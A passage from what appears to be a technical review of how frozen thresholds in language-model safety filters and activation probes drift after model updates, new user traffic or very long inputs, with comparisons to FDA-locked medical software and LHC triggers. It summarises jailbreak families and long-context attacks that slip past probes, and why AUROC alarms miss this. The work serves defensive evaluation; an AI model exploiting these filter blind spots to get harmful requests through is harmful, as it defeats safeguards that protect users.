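Operators still have good reasons to leave a threshold alone once they have set it. With a fixed model and a fixed threshold, the same item always gets the same decision, so an engineer can reproduce a disputed block months later. If a team tests a filter by attacking it at one threshold, the results may not carry over to another, so a manager or regulator who approves the filter based on those tests will want the tested version in service.

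A fixed threshold also helps an operator plan computing capacity for the stage after the filter, but only while the distribution of scores is steady. In the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. If the scores follow a bell curve and all rise by half a standard deviation, that share rises to 13.6%. An operator who cared only about capacity would adjust the threshold to keep the share constant.

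After a threshold is frozen, new users arrive, attackers try new methods, and the company may rewrite its rules or replace the language model. Some changes are easy to overlook. In three of the model updates that Shire and Kim studied, the new release also changed the text or format around each prompt, for example by adding a default system instruction. Some detectors studied by Tehabsim and colleagues score a prompt by comparing it with a stored set of reference prompts, so editing that set can also change the scores.

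### Locked medical software

Medicine has the most formal definition of a frozen system. Much medical software advises a doctor rather than acting alone, but its makers face the same choice between a fixed system and one that adapts to new data. *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper from the US Food and Drug Administration, calls an algorithm "locked" if identical inputs always produce identical outputs. An adaptive algorithm keeps learning, so the same scan could get one result in January and another in June.

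The AI devices the agency had authorised by 2019 were typically locked. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, still described marketed devices that way when it reported on the agency's later guidance. A manufacturer that retrained a locked algorithm would often need a new review before selling the changed version. The 2019 paper groups such changes by whether they affect performance, inputs (such as support for another manufacturer's CT scanners) or intended use.

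A locked algorithm always gives the same output for the same input, but its error rates can still change. For example, if a hospital's patients grow older or sicker, the algorithm may make more errors.

Whether a language-model filter is locked under this definition depends on what one counts as the filter. Shire and Kim replace the language model that the probe reads but leave the probe and its threshold unchanged. The probe alone is still locked, because it gives the same score to the same list of internal numbers. But users deal only with the model and probe together, and that system isn't locked, because the same prompt can now get a different score.

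Since December 29, 2022, US law has allowed a middle course, in which a manufacturer describes future changes in advance and has them reviewed along with the device. Congress created this option by adding a section on change plans to the device statute, according to FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024). FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. The manufacturer can then make these changes without a new submission. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also explains when a modification still needs a new submission.

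Such a plan freezes the procedure for changing the software but allows the software to change. The operator of a safety filter could similarly decide in advance which data to use for a new threshold, which rule to apply and which tests the threshold must pass. This would keep most of the benefits of freezing the threshold, since anyone could check whether the operator had followed the plan.

Someone still has to notice that a change is needed. The FDA has recognised in draft guidance that the performance of AI devices may degrade after release, according to the law firm Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. MedTech Dive reports that a draft from January 2025 covers monitoring after release. In August 2026, the FDA asked for public comment on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release (FDA, 2026).

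### Five things that can shift

The effect of a shift on a filter depends on what has changed. In the table, only one thing changes at a time and the threshold stays frozen.

| What changes | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base rate | stays the same | stays the same | changes |
| The harmless traffic | can change | stays the same | can change |
| The targets | stays the same | can change | can change |
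| The meaning of the label | can change | can change | can change |
| The scoring model | can change | can change | can change |

A change in the base rate alters precision but neither error rate, as in the earlier example of a million requests. The number of blocks also changes little. If a filter has a false-positive rate of 1% and a true-positive rate of 75%, and the share of harmful requests rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, blocks rise from about 10,070 to 10,740 per million requests. An operator who watched only the number of blocks could miss the tenfold rise in harmful requests.

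A threshold chosen to minimise total errors would need to move when the base rate changes. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives an example with bell-shaped scores, where a 5% false-positive budget puts the threshold at 1.65 whatever the base rate. If targets become twice as common as non-targets, the threshold that minimises total errors drops to 0.65, and its false-positive rate is 25.7%.

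The false-positive rate is an average over many kinds of harmless request, so it depends on the mix. Suppose a filter flags 20% of harmless biology questions and 0.8% of other harmless requests. If biology makes up 1% of harmless traffic, the overall rate is about 1%. If a university signs up and biology grows to 5%, the rate rises to about 1.8%, even though every question gets the same score as before. Longer answers can also raise the rate if the filter acts on the highest score in an answer, because they contain more scores that could cross the threshold.

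The true-positive rate is also an average, taken over different kinds of attack. Tehabsim and colleagues test twelve families of jailbreak, including some that add strings of odd characters to a request, translate it into Zulu, or split it into innocent-looking parts. Suppose a filter catches 90% of one kind of attack and 15% of another. It catches 75% overall if four-fifths of the attacks are of the first kind, but only 30% if the proportions reverse. Attackers have an incentive to cause this shift, because they will repeat what works. Re-scoring harmless prompts can't reveal it, because only the mix of attacks has changed.

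When a company changes its definition of a harmful request, a filter's error rates can change even if its decisions stay the same. In the earlier example, a filter blocked 90 of 100 harmful requests and 9,999 of 999,900 harmless ones. Suppose a new rule bans 20,000 of the requests that used to count as harmless, of which the filter was already blocking 4,000. Its true-positive rate falls from 90% to about 20%, because it misses the other 16,000, and its false-positive rate falls from 1% to about 0.6%. Shire and Kim left successive versions of Llama Guard, a family of safety classifiers, out of their main comparisons because the list of hazards had changed along with the model, so they could not have separated the effects of the two changes.

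**The scoring model.** An update to the language model that a probe reads can shift the scores of all prompts at once, both harmless and harmful. The two error rates then tend to move in opposite directions, because a filter that blocks more harmless prompts often catches more harmful ones too. Of the five changes, the operator can study this one most cleanly, by running the same prompts through both versions of the model.

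These changes often happen together. A new, more capable language model may alter the probe's scores and, in the same week, attract different users and more determined attackers.

### The same filter before and after a shift

A simple model shows how large the effects can be. Suppose the scores of harmless items follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and the scores of targets follow N(3,1). The threshold for a 1% false-positive rate is 2.326.

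Now let an update turn every score s into a × s + m. The number m moves all the scores up or down, and a changes their spread. With Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, the new rates are

- false-positive rate = 1 − Φ((T − m) / a)
- true-positive rate = 1 − Φ((T − m − 3a) / a)

The difference between a random target's score and a random harmless item's score has mean 3 and variance 2 before the update, so the AUROC is Φ(3/√2), or 0.983. The AUROC is the same after the update because the order of the items doesn't change.

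| Change to every score | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Add 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% | 0.983 |
| Subtract 0.5 | 0.24% | 57% | 0.983 |
| Multiply by 1.2 | 2.6% | 86% | 0.983 |
| Multiply by 1.2, then add 0.5 | 6.4% | 93% | 0.983 |

By Shire and Kim's definition, the filter has failed closed in every row where the scores rise or spread out, and failed open where they fall. Stretching the scale by a fifth leaves the average harmless score at 0 but pushes many harmless items over the threshold, because the threshold is far above that average.

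Real updates seem to change both the position and the spread of the scores. In one part of their study, Shire and Kim used both changes to account for the new false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of cases. With the change in position alone, they could do this in 73% of cases. They rescaled the actual scores, so they did not have to assume a bell curve.

Whether a shift does harm depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful, a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, and a miss counts as 10,000. The filter's errors total about 260,000 units before the shift, about 154,000 if all scores rise by 0.5, and about 433,000 if they fall by 0.5. On these numbers, failing closed would be an improvement, because the operator's 1% false-alarm budget was too strict to begin with. But the operator didn't choose this change, and it would block about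 24,000 more harmless requests.

The stricter rule of Tong and colleagues offers little protection against a shift. The fifth-highest of 1,000 harmless scores gives a false-positive rate of 0.5% on average, which corresponds to a threshold of about 2.58 in this model. At that threshold, the filter catches about 66% of targets instead of 75%. A rise of only 0.25 in the scores uses up the rule's safety margin, and a rise of 0.5 takes the false-positive rate to 1.9%. The margin is meant to cover chance variation in the calibration sample, and a shift of that size is several times larger. With 10,000 calibration items, the margin would be smaller and would reduce detection by only about two percentage points.

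### How AUROC misses the damage

Real updates rarely preserve the order of the items perfectly, but the error rates can still change a lot while the AUROC barely changes.

AUROC equals the share of targets that outscore a harmless item, averaged over all harmless items. If an update changes the scores of only 2% of the harmless items, that average can't move by more than 0.02. But if those items all move from below the threshold to above it, a false-positive rate of 1% becomes 3%. The filter's operator cares about the top 1% of harmless scores, while the other 99% mostly determine the average. Tehabsim and colleagues cite a similar argument by the security researcher Carlini and colleagues that AUROC averages over all false-positive rates, including rates so high that nobody would run a filter at them.

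An alarm based on AUROC can therefore come very late. Shire and Kim examined one that goes off when the AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or drops below 0.70, using criteria from earlier work by Duan. Suppose that only the harmless scores rise in the bell-curve model, which makes them harder to separate from the targets. A rise of 0.5 lowers the AUROC from 0.983 to 0.961 and more than triples the false-positive rate, but does not trigger the alarm. The alarm goes off only after a rise of about 0.88, when the false-positive rate has reached 7.4%.

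The AUROC can also fall while the filter's decisions stay the same. If harmless items with very low scores move closer to the threshold without reaching it, they may outscore some low-scoring targets, which lowers the AUROC.

AUROC can still help show whether a new threshold would be enough to fix the problem. If AUROC has not dropped, the scores probably still separate harmful items from harmless ones overall, and the operator may only need to change the threshold. In the example where all scores rise by 0.5, raising the threshold by 0.5 restores both error rates exactly. If AUROC has fallen sharply, no threshold will restore the old performance.

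### Strict thresholds move by larger factors

The same shift multiplies a small false-positive rate by a larger factor than it does a large rate. The table again uses the bell curve of harmless scores, with a different threshold for each budget.

| Budget | Threshold | Add 0.5 | Subtract 0.5 | Multiply by 1.2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 1.645 | 12.6% | 1.6% | 8.5% |
| 1% | 2.326 | 3.4% | 0.24% | 2.6% |
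| 0.1% | 3.090 | 0.48% | 0.017% | 0.50% |

Adding 0.5 to every score multiplies the false alarms by 2.5 at the 5% threshold, by 3.4 at the 1% threshold and by 4.8 at the 0.1% threshold. A bell curve falls off ever more steeply with distance from its centre. Far out, the few items above the threshold are outnumbered by those just below it, and a small rise carries many of these across. For a small shift, the proportional change in the rate is roughly the size of the shift times

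φ(T) / (1 − Φ(T))

where φ(T) is the height of the curve at the threshold. This ratio is 2.1 at the 5% threshold, 2.7 at the 1% threshold and 3.4 at the 0.1% threshold.

The pattern depends on the shape of the tail. If the number of harmless items fell by the same proportion with every step up the scale, as in an exponential distribution, adding a constant to the scores would multiply false alarms by the same factor at every threshold. With an even heavier tail, false alarms would change by a smaller factor at the stricter threshold. An operator can check the shape on the calibration scores, though a sample of 1,000 has only about ten items beyond the 1% threshold and one beyond the 0.1% threshold.

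An error rate can grow by a larger factor and still affect fewer additional people. In the example, the 5% filter blocks another 76,000 of every million harmless requests after the shift, and the 1% filter another 24,000. But the 1% filter ends up proportionally further from the rate its operator promised, which also matters to anyone who planned staff or computing around that rate.

Shire and Kim's data fit the bell-curve pattern in the cases that matter most, the 11 of their 18 main comparisons that failed closed or open at the 1% threshold. In all 11, the error rate changed by a smaller factor at the 5% threshold. In the most extreme case, false alarms rose about 17-fold at 1% and about 5-fold at 5%.

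The pattern was different in Shire and Kim's second test, which measured whether the filter missed its target rate by more than chance variation in the calibration sample could explain. Of seven updates tested on the same collection of prompts, six caused such a miss at a target rate of 5%, but only two did at 1%. Chance variation matters less at 5%, because about fifty of 1,000 items lie above the threshold instead of ten, but Shire and Kim found that this did not fully explain the difference. An operator with a strict threshold may therefore face a larger relative change and have more trouble proving that it happened.

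## What happened when frozen language-model filters met new data

Researchers have tested frozen filters in two main ways. Some kept the prompts the same but replaced or perturbed the language model that a probe reads. Others kept the filter and the model the same but changed the prompts' authors, length or source collection. Error rates often changed a lot, sometimes towards blocking too many prompts and sometimes towards blocking too few.

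### A new version of the language model

Shire and Kim built each frozen probe from 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts and compared its error rates at the 1% threshold before and after an update to the language model. Their main results cover 18 test cells, each pairing one update with one collection of prompts.

In most of the first nine cells, the update turned a base model, which only continues a text, into a chat model that follows instructions. Eight of these nine cells failed closed. In the second nine, nearly all the models were already chat models, and the updates were newer releases or later stages of training. Two of these cells failed closed, one failed open, and six stayed within a factor of two of the old false-positive rate. The table shows seven of the 18 cells.

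| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% to 79.1% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3% to 68.1% | 0.920 to 0.921 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first chat stage | 5.9 | 71.0% to 89.8% | 0.973 to 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% to 57.0% | 0.916 to 0.916 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37.1% to 42.7% | 0.909 to 0.913 |
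| OLMo 2 7B, last stage of chat training | 1.1 | 83.1% to 83.5% | 0.986 to 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% to 36.5% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

In the worst case, shown in the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The multiplier of 17.4 is an average over many splits of the prompts, so it differs from the ratio of these two rates. The AUROC fell by only 0.0058, and no other cell's AUROC changed by more.

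The true-positive rate rose in all ten cells that failed closed. After the first Mistral update, the probe caught twice as many harmful prompts as before. If 100 of a million requests were harmful, it would catch about 40 more of the harmful ones and block about 141,000 more harmless ones. The operator would be better off only if missing a harmful request were at least 3,600 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

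The one cell that failed open is the more worrying for safety. When Mistral's chat model went from version 0.1 to 0.2, false positives fell to about a twentieth of their old rate, but the share of harmful prompts that the probe missed rose from 26% to 64%. The release left the text around each prompt unchanged but altered some of the model's settings for handling long inputs. An operator who relied on user complaints would have thought the filter had improved. Shire and Kim draw no conclusion from this single cell about how often updates fail open.

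Running the same Mistral model on a different type of graphics processor changed the false-positive rate by less than 0.3%, so the hardware didn't cause the large shifts, at least for that model. The linear probe didn't cause them either, since a small neural network used in its place failed closed in seven of the first nine cells.

A change in the mean and spread of the harmless scores explains most of the damage. This explanation succeeded in 90.5% of 63 cases, which covered the nine second-phase updates at seven layers of the model each, but many of these cases were easy because the false-positive rate had barely changed. In the 22 cases where the rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the mean and spread together predicted the new rate to within that factor in 17, and the mean alone did so in nine.

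Shire and Kim took the mean and spread from the scores after the update, so their calculation explains a past change and doesn't forecast one. When they shifted the scores artificially, it came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate in 65.6% of cases, and all the failures came from downward shifts. Few harmless prompts remain above the threshold after such a shift, so the rate depends on a handful of unusual ones.

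Shire and Kim warn against concluding that turning a base model into a chat model does more damage than later updates do, because the two phases also differed in other ways. In the first, they gave every model the bare prompt, even chat models that normally expect formatting around it, while in the second they used each chat model's own format. An anonymous paper they describe does support the conclusion, since it found that updates to a model with chat training moved a frozen 5% threshold less than updates to a base model did.

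The second-phase results also depend on which part of the input the probe uses. In the main results, it uses hidden states averaged over the user's message. When Shire and Kim used only the last position in the formatted prompt, and reselected the layer and settings for that position, no update in this phase failed closed. The Llama 3 chat update, which had failed closed in the main results, failed open.

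### Fine-tuning for safety

Companies also change models between releases by fine-tuning them, or training them further on a smaller set of examples. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, compared this with quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Most frozen probes still worked after quantisation, but fine-tuning often made them stale by criteria based on AUROC. None of Shire and Kim's 18 cells would have counted as stale by those criteria.

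Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B on general instructions and, in separate runs, on two collections of conversations meant to make a model safer. Averaged over layers, the frozen probe's false-positive rate ended up five to seven times as far from its target on a logarithmic scale after safety training as after general instruction training. One of the safety collections contained some of the test prompts, which makes its result less reliable, but the other had a similar effect without any known overlap.

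After only 25 steps of safety training on the cleaner collection, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target. After 100 steps it was about ten times the target, which contradicted Shire and Kim's prediction that more training would do more damage. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side of the model's internal space that the probe treats as harmful, but they haven't shown that this is the cause. They also ran each kind of training only once, on one model.

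If the pattern holds elsewhere, a company that releases a model fine-tuned to behave more safely could also cause its probe to block many more harmless users.

### Noise in place of an update

*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) simulated drift instead of testing real updates. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model produces to represent a text. The data were 10,000 comments from news sites, half of them toxic. They then perturbed the test embeddings, for example by adding random noise, and left the classifier unchanged.

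The AUROC started between 0.85 and 0.90. It fell by less than five points at a noise level below 0.01. At a noise level of 0.028 it was 0.50, no better than chance, and changing the threshold could not have fixed the classifier.

The classifier's errors were hard to detect from its confidence. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with a confidence above 0.8. In this kind of classifier, confidence depends on how far an item lies from the boundary between the two classes, so random noise can cause a confident error by pushing an item far onto the wrong side.

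The noise may have been much larger than Sahoo and colleagues report. They say that a level of 0.02 turns an embedding by about one degree, but their formula for random noise adds an independent error of that size to each of the embedding's 896 or more numbers. For an embedding of length 1, the combined error has a length of about 0.6, which would turn it by about 31 degrees. If this calculation is right, the experiment shows the effect of a severe disturbance and does not support the claim that tiny changes are enough.

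The researchers also report a similar collapse when they added one fixed vector to every embedding. This is hard to explain, because with a linear classifier it would change every score by the same amount and leave their order unchanged. The researchers rescaled the embeddings afterwards, but that should have only a small effect at these noise levels.

Sahoo and colleagues warn in their appendix that real updates may behave differently. Shire and Kim's results suggest that they do, since their real updates hardly changed the AUROC. Sahoo and colleagues' further claim that instruction training makes a model harder to safeguard is also weak. They compared a base model with 0.6 billion parameters to an instruction-trained one with 4 billion, so the difference in size could account for the result.

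### Real users instead of curated prompts

A model update can raise a filter's false positives much more on one kind of harmless prompt than on another. Shire and Kim found that updating Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini raised a probe's false positives by only 17% on their main collection. On 250 safe prompts from XSTest, a test of excessive caution, the same probe flagged 2.2 times as many after the update. An operator who checked only the main collection would have missed the larger increase.

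Tehabsim and colleagues kept the language model fixed and changed the harmless prompts. They tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals and one based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. They set the detectors' thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of written instructions, and then applied them to ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real chatbot users. The table gives the false-positive rates on ToxicChat.

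| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

MTK, the detector studied most closely, compares a prompt's hidden states with those of 1,600 stored prompts, half harmless and half malicious. Its false-positive rate was close to the intended 5% on held-out Dolly prompts, but two to five times that on real users' prompts. On WildChat, the rate was also above 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and language model.

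Chance in drawing the 200 calibration prompts can't explain most of the false-positive rates in the table, because it could plausibly produce rates only up to about 9%. When the researchers calibrated MTK on an equally small sample of ToxicChat, the false-positive rate was lower than with Dolly. Hidden attacks in the supposedly harmless traffic don't explain the high rates either, since removing WildChat prompts with obvious jailbreak signs made little difference.

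MTK and the linear probe exceeded their budgets, perhaps partly because they had already used other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text. They therefore scored new Dolly prompts as especially harmless, which made the threshold too low for prompts from people who write differently. Perplexity uses no such examples, but it also exceeded its budget with all four models.

Calibrating on ToxicChat instead brought MTK's false-positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but the higher threshold also lowered detection rates. Averaged over the twelve jailbreak families, MTK's detection rate fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama 2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama 3. The linear probe's rate on Vicuna fell from 76.5% to 40.3%. Much of the detectors' earlier success had come from blocking far more harmless prompts than their false-positive limit allowed.

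The remaining detection varied widely between attack families. With Llama 3, MTK caught 95.6% of one family but only 0.2% of another, even though it ranked the second family well (AUROC 0.918). With Llama 2, it caught 11.4% of that second family at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and 100% at 7.6%. Nearly all of these attacks scored just below the threshold, so a small change in the harmless traffic could determine whether the filter caught almost all of them or very few.

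The attack families that detectors missed also varied between language models. On Mistral, MTK caught every attack in the family it missed on Llama 3, but only about one in nine from two other families. Eleven of the 16 combinations of language model and internal detector caught less than 20% of the attacks in at least one large family that they ranked well. At a 1% budget, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

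MTK's stored prompts mattered as much as its threshold. On Mistral, with the test prompts fixed, detection of one attack family ranged from 0% to 100% depending on which stored prompts were drawn. On Llama 3, adding malicious examples that resembled the family MTK had missed raised detection of that family from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. Updating the stored prompts to deal with a new attack may therefore weaken the filter against old ones.

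A missed attack prompt doesn't always lead to harm, because the language model may refuse it or give a useless answer. The researchers checked 40 answers that an automated judge had counted as harmful and found that only three contained harmful content that someone could act on. Their detection rates measure how many attack prompts the filter would stop, but are a poor guide to how much damage the rest would do. The attacks were published ones that nobody had adapted to these detectors, so a determined attacker could get more prompts past them.

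### Inputs of up to a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues found the most extreme case of failing open when they gave their Gemini probes very long inputs. The probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained them and chose their thresholds on short prompts. They then placed harmful requests among whole code repositories, in inputs that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

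The table compares several ways of turning the hidden states into one score. It also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that the researchers prompted to act as a classifier.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary inputs flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average over all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
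| Highest-scoring single tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, with long training inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The plain average fails because a short harmful request barely changes the mean of 900,000 tokens. The probe in the second row learns to give suspicious tokens more weight, but the many ordinary tokens still outweigh them. The false-positive rate for long inputs was zero, so an operator who monitored only false alarms would have found nothing wrong with a probe that missed seven out of eight attacks.

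Scoring an input by its highest-scoring tokens solves this problem but causes false alarms on long inputs, which have more chances of an accidental high score. The version in the table flagged 44% of ordinary long inputs, and another version flagged 82%.

The researchers' preferred design averages the scores over every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average, so a single odd token has less effect but a harmful passage still stands out. This probe missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of ordinary long inputs, although its training data contained no long inputs. Training the weighted-average probe on long inputs worked about as well but increased the training cost 22-fold.

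The new design still missed 26% of attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another language model had rewritten to get past filters. Flash missed about half as many of each. No method was best on every test, and many of the differences were small compared with the margins of error.

To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues gave ordinary false positives ten times the weight of misses. This may seem to contradict the view that a miss is far worse than a false alarm, but the weights apply to rates rather than to individual mistakes, and there are far more harmless requests than attacks. They minimised 50 × FPR + 5 × (1 − TPR) on short validation prompts. Matching this to the expected cost in a stream with base rate π gives

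c_FN / c_FP = 0.1 × (1 − π) / π

Under these weights, one miss therefore counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms if one request in 10,000 is an attack, and as much as about 100,000 if one in a million is.

The researchers also combined the probe with Flash in a cascade. The probe passes inputs with very low scores, blocks those with very high scores, and sends the rest to Flash. When about 8% of inputs went to Flash, the cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone on the paper's weighted measure. The paper reports that a cascade can do this with roughly a fiftieth of Flash's computation, though the margins of error overlap for most settings.

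A cascade like this depends on two frozen thresholds instead of one. If a shift in the data lowers the scores of attacks enough for the probe to pass them on its own, they never reach Flash. This is why the plain average would be a poor first stage for long inputs, however good the second stage was.

The work informed the probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini, but the paper gives no error rates from that deployment. Its ordinary short prompts included real user traffic with personal information removed, which makes the study more realistic than most of the others, but the researchers assembled the long inputs artificially.

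### Datasets the filter has never seen

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested how much of a prompt classifier's success comes from having trained on the same datasets it is tested on. He collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. Usually, a classifier is trained on some prompts from every dataset and tested on others from the same datasets. Fomin instead trained it on all the datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

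A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 on the usual test and 0.912 on the stricter one. Across four language models, the gap between the two tests ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. On the six datasets with an official test set, accuracy was 1.2 to 25.4 points lower when the classifier had not trained on the dataset being tested.

Many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a classifier can do well by recognising where a prompt came from. For example, every email in one collection is harmless, and every chatbot prompt in another is an attack. Fomin found that a separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the prompt's internal features with 96.6% accuracy. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features in his attack classifiers depended on particular datasets. Standard methods for making classifiers more general did not close the gap.

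The AUROC gap probably reflects both poorer ranking within datasets and differences in how the classifiers scale their scores. Each dataset in the strict test has its own classifier, and the overall AUROC compares scores from all of them. If one classifier's scores run higher than another's, the overall AUROC can fall even if each ranks its own prompts well. Accuracy on single datasets avoids this problem, but it also depends on the cut-off between attack and harmless prompts, so a drop in accuracy could come from poor ranking, a misplaced cut-off, or both.

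Products already on sale can also miss unfamiliar attacks. The abstract of an earlier version of *When Benchmarks Lie* reports that two production filters and a language model used as a judge caught only 7% to 37% of indirect attacks, which reach an AI agent through material such as emails and documents.

### A self-harm detector moves from Reddit to chat logs

Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, trained a detector for text about self-harm on Reddit posts, taking harmful examples from a forum about suicide and harmless ones from a forum for teenagers. They also had 20,000 labelled log entries from language models in use inside a company.

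| | Reddit posts | Chat logs |
|---|---:|---:|
| True-positive rate | 96.0% | 36.0% |
| False-positive rate | 1.8% | 0.37% |
| Precision | 98.1% | 30.2% |

The percentages imply that only 89 of the 20,000 log entries were about self-harm. The detector caught 32 of them, missed 57 and raised 74 false alarms.

The detector became much worse at catching self-harm, with its miss rate rising from 4% on Reddit to 64% on the logs. Its false-positive rate fell to about a fifth of its Reddit level, although Zhang and Ren describe the detector as almost unusable because it refused too many harmless inputs. Precision fell because self-harm was so rare in the logs, and it would have been even lower, at about 20%, if the detector had kept its Reddit error rates.

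To test whether machine-written text had caused the fall on the logs, the researchers had a language model paraphrase the Reddit posts. The true-positive rate fell from 96.0% to 69.9%, while the false-positive rate barely changed. The style of the text therefore seems to matter, but the paraphrasing may also have removed some of the evidence. In one printed example, it dropped the sentences in which the writer described feeling alone. The fall was also less than half as large as the fall on the logs, which cover many more subjects than the two Reddit forums.

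Even the logs were probably easier to filter than real traffic, because Zhang and Ren kept only entries on which all five human annotators agreed. This removed the ambiguous cases, where a filter is most likely to make a mistake.

### Mostly open models and public prompts

The studies measured different things, so their numbers can't be combined into one failure rate.

| Study | What changed | Models | Test material | Effect on AUROC |
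|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shire and Kim | Language model | Open, up to 9 billion parameters | Public datasets | At most 0.006 |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Embeddings, artificially | Open, up to 4 billion | Public comments | Fell to about 0.50 |
| Tehabsim and colleagues | Harmless prompts | Open, 7 to 8 billion | Public datasets, some from real users | Not compared before and after |
| Kramár and colleagues | Length and type of input | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Company data, partly real traffic | Not reported |
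| Fomin | Source of the prompts | Mainly open, 2 to 27 billion | Public datasets | Fell by 0.08 to 0.17 |
| Zhang and Ren | Source of the text | Text classifier | Company chat logs | Not reported |

An operator who knew only that something had changed could not have predicted whether a filter would block too much or miss too much. Most of the base-to-chat updates led to too many blocks, as did the move to real users' prompts, while long inputs and the company's chat logs led to too many misses. The result also depended on the filter. On the same long inputs, one Gemini probe missed nearly everything and another flagged almost half of ordinary traffic.

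None of these studies followed a deployed filter through a shift in the data. Even the two with company data took samples and tested the filter on them separately. Real operators may notice and correct some problems sooner, or protect a model with several filters that don't all fail together. But they also face attackers who adapt, which most of these experiments left out.

Researchers also tend to test shifts they expect to cause trouble, so the share of failures is probably higher in published experiments than in ordinary use. The second phase of Shire and Kim's work guards against this bias best, because they fixed the rule for choosing updates before seeing any scores. Three of those nine updates raised or lowered the false-positive rate by at least a factor of two. Nine updates to small open models are too few to estimate the risk for a large commercial one, but a failure rate near one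 in three would be enough reason to re-measure a filter after every update.

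## Collider triggers that discard data for good

An operator who discovers that a language-model filter has drifted can run stored prompts through it again to find its mistakes. Physicists at a particle collider can't do this with the collisions their trigger rejected, because no record of them exists. They do know that the data will shift, though, because the beams weaken during every run.

### From 40 million crossings a second to 3,000

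Protons travel round the Large Hadron Collider in bunches, and two bunches can cross inside a detector every 25 nanoseconds, or 40 million times a second. Some bunch slots are empty, so the actual rate is at most about 30 million crossings a second, the figure the SMARTHEP Network gives. A single crossing usually produces dozens of proton collisions. Physicists call the data from one crossing an event, and the overlapping collisions pileup.

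The trigger selects events in two stages. The first runs on reconfigurable chips and uses only coarse information from parts of the detector. At CMS, it has to reduce 40 million events a second to 100,000, according to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025). The second stage is software running on a large group of ordinary computers. It can use data from the whole detector and spend far longer on each event. At ATLAS, the LHC's other large general-purpose detector, this stage kept about 3,000 events a second for full analysis, according to slides from ATLAS (2024).

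A false alarm at the first stage passes an uninteresting event to the second stage, where it uses processing capacity. The second stage at CMS spends about 0.6 seconds on an average event, so an extra 1,000 uninteresting events a second would occupy roughly 600 processor cores. If false alarms fill the available capacity, physicists have to raise thresholds elsewhere and will miss more of the events they want. A missed event is unavailable to every future analysis, including those nobody has thought of yet.

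Physicists wrote most of the selection rules for phenomena they expected to see. One common rule concerns jets, which are sprays of particles from a collision. The trigger adds up the jets' momentum at right angles to the beam and keeps the event if this sum, called H_T, is large enough. CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026) counts 141 purpose-built algorithms in the first stage, and the trigger keeps an event if any one of them accepts it. If a new kind of particle produced events that satisfied none of them, the trigger would discard those events without anyone noticing.

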